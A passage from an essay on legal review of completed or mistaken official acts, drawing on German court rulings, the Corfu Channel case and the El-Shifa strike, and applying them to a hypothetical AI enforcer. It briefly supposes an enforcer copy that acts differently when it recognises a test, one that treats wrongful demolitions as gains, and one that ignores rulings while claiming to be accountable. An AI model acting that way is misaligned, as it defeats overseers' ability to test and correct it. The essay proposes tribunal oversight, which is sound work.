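The Dortmund ban was short, but the judges didn't think it was serious enough to justify a ruling on whether it had been lawful. Their examples of serious interference included violations of human dignity, telephone surveillance, and official conduct so clearly wrong that it looks arbitrary. Every unwelcome order restricts somebody's freedom to act, so without this requirement people could sue over any brief police order just to find out whether it was lawful. The judges said that German administrative courts protect individual rights and don't supervise officials in general.

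The plant's owners would probably qualify, because the accusation has damaged their reputation and they may want to claim damages. Compensation wouldn't necessarily end their case. Omnilex's *Inzidentkontrolle eines Überlassungsverbots für Silvester-Feuerwerke im Rahmen des Infektionsschutzes* (2024) reports a ruling on a government ban that stopped sellers from supplying fireworks to the public at New Year during the pandemic. A seller who had received state payments could still ask the court to review the ban.

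But the German test gives little weight to correcting a mistake for its own sake. An owner who has given up making vaccines and has no reputation to repair might not get a ruling under either this test or the American exception for disputes that may recur.

### House searches that were already over

German courts used to be much less willing to review a completed search. *Ein Stückchen mehr Rechtsstaat*, an article by the civil-liberties group Humanistische Union, calls the old rule a mockery because people could challenge a search order only while the search was still going on. There were exceptions, such as when a search might happen again, but courts often ignored them.

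In its *Beschluß des Zweiten Senats vom 30. April 1997* (1997), Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, abandoned the position it had taken in 1978. Two of the four complainants had bought radio receivers by mail order. German law let them own the receivers but not operate them, and judges had ordered searches, reasoning that anyone who buys a radio probably operates it. Prosecutors dropped both cases and returned the radios. One of the men pointed out that he meant to keep his, so the police could search again on the same grounds. The regional court still rejected his complaint because the search was over.

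The other two cases concerned a bank card. A man accused his former girlfriend of keeping a card for his account, though she had told him in writing that she was entitled to use it. The police searched her flat and learned that she had moved out and that her brother collected her post. They telephoned the judge, who immediately approved a search of the brother's home. The police didn't find the card. The judge later explained that he had assumed the police were right and asked no questions. He wrote that calls like this usually came on hectic mornings, when people kept bursting into his office and the phone rang at least every three minutes.

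The constitutional court held that people must be able to get a ruling on a serious interference with a basic right, even after its effects have ended, if that kind of interference is usually over before a court can rule. House searches are an example. The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, generally requires a judge to approve a search, but the judge almost always decides without hearing the occupant. A later review is therefore the occupant's first chance to respond. A criminal trial can't replace that review, because it decides whether someone is guilty, which doesn't settle whether the search was lawful.

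The court sent the four cases back without deciding whether the searches had been lawful, but it told the regional court to examine whether the police had needed to search for a card that the woman openly said she had. The Bundesverfassungsgericht's *BVerfG 1 BvR 58/23* (2023) adds a limit. Occupants must complain that the search violated their home, and the fact that it took place there is not enough.

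Whether the plant was innocent is likewise a separate question from whether the enforcer acted properly, and the owners need answers to both. A ruling that the enforcer "acted lawfully on the evidence it had" might leave neighbours thinking that the owners made a pathogen. Suspects can need their reputations restored even though the law presumes them innocent until a court convicts them, because neighbours and customers often don't. Germany's federal prosecutor had argued otherwise to the constitutional court, saying that because of this presumption suspects generally have no reputation to restore.

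The telephone search shows why having to give reasons matters. The judge's admission came out only because the brother kept complaining after the search had ended. An AI enforcer won't be too busy to read a file, but it might rely on another system's summary much as the judge relied on the police. Some of its evidence may also be secret. German law partly addresses this problem by letting a special panel of judges read a file that officials have withheld as secret and decide whether they were entitled to withhold it.

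### The Corfu Channel

Sometimes the injured side wants only a declaration. In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, killing sailors. Three weeks later the British navy swept the channel for mines against Albania's express wishes, with an aircraft carrier and cruisers standing by. Britain argued that it had to secure the mines as evidence before anyone could remove them.

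The International Court of Justice (1949) rejected this defence. It thought that a right to enter another country to collect evidence would in practice belong to the most powerful states. The judges held unanimously that the minesweeping had violated Albania's sovereignty, and that saying so was "in itself appropriate satisfaction". Albania's lawyers had asked for exactly this declaration. (Albania did worse on the rest of the case. By eleven votes to five, the court held it responsible for the explosions, and left the amount of compensation for later.)

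A declaration could be a nearly complete remedy here because Britain's wrong was mostly that it ignored Albania's right to refuse, and the court said that Albania's consent mattered. If the enforcer overrode the right of the plant owners' community to govern itself, the owners suffered a similar wrong, and a declaration would be adequate for that. It would not be adequate for the 100 units' worth of buildings and equipment they also lost.

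### A factory in Sudan

On 20 August 1998, American missiles destroyed the El-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Sudan, two weeks after al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. President Bill Clinton said the factory was associated with Osama bin Laden's network and was producing an ingredient of nerve gas. The owners said it made more than half of the medicines used in Sudan. By their account, the United States didn't know who owned the factory when it attacked, and after it found out, unnamed officials began telling reporters that the owner, Salah Idris, was a front man for bin Laden.

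This is the closest historical parallel to the plant case, and the owners got neither money nor an answer. The CIA refused to pay them or withdraw the allegations, a court dismissed their claim for $50 million, and a bill to compensate the victims never got out of a congressional committee. In a second lawsuit, the owners eventually dropped their claims for money. They asked instead for declarations that the government had broken international law by not compensating them for a mistaken attack and that its statements about them were defamatory, and for an order to retract those statements.

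In the D.C. Circuit's *El-Shifa Pharmaceutical Industries Company v. United States of America* (2010), all nine judges agreed to dismiss the case. Five of them relied on the political question doctrine, under which American courts leave certain decisions to the president and Congress. They said they had no standard for judging when a military strike is justified. The owners argued that they needed to show only that the attack was mistaken, but the five judges replied that deciding this would mean guessing what the president would have done with better information. They refused to call the attack unjustified, but added that "we do not mean to imply that the contrary is true".

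The other four judges thought that no law gave the owners a claim. They objected to the majority's reasoning, and Judge Douglas Ginsburg complained that it replaced a doctrine about political questions with one about political *decisions*. The Harvard Law Review's comment, *Constitutional Law — Political Question Doctrine*, summarises the result as protecting officials' potentially defamatory allegations.

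The majority noted that courts review seizures of supposed enemy property under a statute, and that the Constitution seems to require a later hearing for owners who say they aren't enemies. A foreign owner might therefore get a hearing over a seized warehouse but not over a bombed one, though the bombing is much harder to undo.

The two reasons the majority gave would be weaker if the enforcer were an AI. An AI's mandate can set a standard in advance, such as the limit *L* on the risk a seal may carry. The tribunal could also test what the enforcer would have done with better information, instead of guessing. It could give a copy of the enforcer the correct shipping record, along with everything else the enforcer knew that day, and see whether the copy still orders the demolition. A copy that recognised the test might behave differently, so the tribunal should mix such cases in with ordinary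 ones.

### One mistake in many copies

A hundred human inspectors who each assess ten plants will make different mistakes. One may misread shipping records while another trusts a lying informant, and a ruling against the first may do nothing about the second. An AI enforcer may run as a hundred identical copies, as Forethought's nightwatchmen might, and all of them would share any bug. But this also makes correction more valuable, because one change can fix every copy.

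Suppose the enforcer suspects 1,000 plants on similar evidence and would wrongly destroy 10 percent of them. A ruling on the first plant shows that the enforcer has been misreading one type of record. Correcting this lowers the figure to 8 percent, so it destroys 80 innocent plants instead of 100. At 100 units each, the 20 plants it spares are worth 2,000 units, although the owners of the first plant get nothing.

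This assumes that the ruling changes the rules the enforcer actually follows. If there is only a one in four chance of that, the expected saving is 500 units. If the enforcer records the ruling but carries on as before, the saving is zero.

It also assumes that the correction doesn't help the guilty. If the enforcer learns to trust a type of shipping record too readily, a guilty community may escape suspicion. One such release would do 2,000 units of harm, cancelling the entire gain. Guilty operators can also learn from a published ruling what an innocent record looks like, so the tribunal might have to keep some details secret, at least until the enforcer has another way to check them.

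The calculation also counts all 1,000 plants, as if the ruling came before the enforcer had dealt with any of them. Suppose instead that the enforcer deals with 20 plants a day and the tribunal takes 30 days to rule. The enforcer will have dealt with 600 by then, so the correction spares 8 of the remaining 400 and saves 800 units. If the copies destroyed every suspected plant on the first morning, the ruling would come too late for the other owners as well.

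Under German procedure, when more than twenty cases challenge the same official measure, a court can decide one or several suitable cases first and suspend the rest. If a hundred owners say that the enforcer misread the same type of record, the tribunal could likewise hear the clearest case immediately and have the enforcer seal the other plants until it rules.

### Courts for AI constitutions

Judges can't normally change how an official thinks, but a developer can retrain an AI. *Courts for AI Constitutions* (Darmon and Reed, 2026) proposes a way to connect rulings with training. Developers such as Anthropic publish "constitutions", documents that describe how their models should behave. These contain vague phrases such as "overwhelming" evidence, and nobody has the job of publicly settling what those phrases mean.

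Under the proposal, users could press a button to flag something a model did that they object to, and the model could flag cases it was unsure about. An AI would pass on the complaints that raise a new and widely relevant problem. A court of perhaps five to seven full-time staff would choose which to hear, invite public comments, and publish its decisions with reasons. The developer would use the decisions as examples when training its next model, and current models could look them up while deciding what to do.

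That second route matters a great deal if the enforcer acts quickly. In the example with 20 plants a day, a ruling on day 30 saves 800 units if every copy can read it that day. If the developer instead needs 20 more days to train a new model, the enforcer will have dealt with all 1,000 plants by then.

Darmon and Reed contrast their court with the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to hear appeals about posts on its platforms. They count fewer than 250 cases in over five years, against hundreds of billions of content decisions. Meta applied each ruling only to identical posts in a similar context, and could reject the board's broader recommendations. Darmon and Reed expect a model to generalise from a few well-reasoned rulings, and cite research in which models applied moral norms to new situations after training on very few examples. This is encouraging, but a model can also generalise too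 far, and a ruling about one shipping record might then protect a pathogen factory.

The proposal doesn't fully fit an AI enforcer. It is designed for disputes about what a rule means, but the enforcer in the plant case interpreted the rule correctly and got the facts wrong. The court would also have to rule on evidence, such as what a certain kind of record can prove. It might never hear the case, because one suggested filter requires complaints from a minimum number of users, and when the first community lost its plant, no other community would have a complaint yet.

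A bigger problem is that Darmon and Reed put the court inside the company, arguing that outsiders can't modify a model and lack the technical knowledge. The tribunal should be independent of the developer as well as the enforcer. It can write the ruling and leave the developer's engineers to carry it out. The tribunal would then test the modified enforcer on old cases the engineers haven't seen, to check that it spares more of the innocent plants and still catches the guilty ones.

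### A record that narrows the enforcer's powers

Many rulings together can show how often the enforcer is wrong, which a single ruling can't. Suppose the enforcer has demolished plants that it considered 95 percent likely to be guilty, and the tribunal examines 40 of them at random. If the estimate is right, about two of the 40 should be innocent. If the tribunal finds six, the enforcer is probably overconfident, because with an accurate enforcer a sample would include six or more innocent plants only about 1.4 percent of the time.

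This could change what the enforcer is allowed to do. On the earlier figures, demolition has a lower expected loss than sealing only when the probability of guilt is above about 93 percent. If only 85 percent of the plants it rates as 95 percent likely to be guilty are in fact guilty, demolishing one has an expected loss of 15 units, compared with 6.7 for sealing it. The mandate could then require the enforcer to seal such plants until its estimates improve.

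The sample used to measure the enforcer's error rate has to be random, because the cases that owners appeal are not representative. Suppose the enforcer destroys 1,000 plants, 50 of which belong to innocent owners. All 50 innocent owners appeal, and so do 95 of the 950 guilty ones. About a third of the appellants are innocent, although the enforcer was wrong only 5 percent of the time. The bias can also go the other way. If owners know that an appeal will get them nothing, many innocent ones won't bother, and the enforcer will seem more accurate than it is. The tribunal should therefore pay the costs of people who appeal and examine some demolitions that nobody has challenged.

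### Using the appellant for other people's benefit

Someone might object that this uses the owners for other people's benefit. They lose their plant, and the tribunal treats their loss as a lesson for the enforcer. A right of appeal is supposed to belong to the appellant, so showing that it helps strangers doesn't show that it is worth anything to the appellant.

The owners lose nothing more from the ruling. They choose whether to appeal, and some would do so to spare others the same loss. If they would rather not relive it, the tribunal can examine the enforcer's files without them. Discarding the information would be worse, because the owners would be no better off and another 20 communities would lose their plants.

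The objection is much stronger against an enforcer that treats the lessons from a ruling as a reason to demolish. Destroying one innocent plant loses 100 units, and the resulting ruling may save 2,000, so an enforcer that simply added up the totals might count a wrongful demolition as a success. Even by that count, demolition would be a mistake whenever a seal would hold, because sealing the plant leads to the same ruling for a loss of 5 units plus a small risk of a release, and preserves the evidence.

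The objection also shows that the owners are owed something. Their appeal saved others 2,000 units, twenty times what they lost, which is a further reason to fund compensation with a levy on the communities the enforcer protects.

### Rulings that change nothing

A tribunal can also do harm, because an enforcer that loses case after case and changes nothing can still cite the tribunal as proof that it is accountable. The majority in *El-Shifa* had a similar worry about courts and warned, in a phrase borrowed from the Supreme Court, against letting politicians "cloak their work in the neutral colors of judicial action".

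Refusing to rule doesn't avoid this problem, because it tends to help whichever side has already acted. After the D.C. Circuit declined to say whether the attack was a mistake, the government's account of the factory stood, though no court had tested it.

A better safeguard is for each ruling to have consequences for the enforcer, even when it can't help the owners. The tribunal could give the enforcer ten days to show what it has changed, and then test it on similar cases. If it still makes the same error, it would lose its authority to demolish anything on that kind of evidence. The ruling should also state what the owners lost and that nobody has restored it, so that a finding in their favour isn't mistaken for a remedy. If the enforcer keeps its powers whatever the tribunal finds, communities would have good reason to stop appealing, because their participation would only make the enforcer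 look more accountable than it is.
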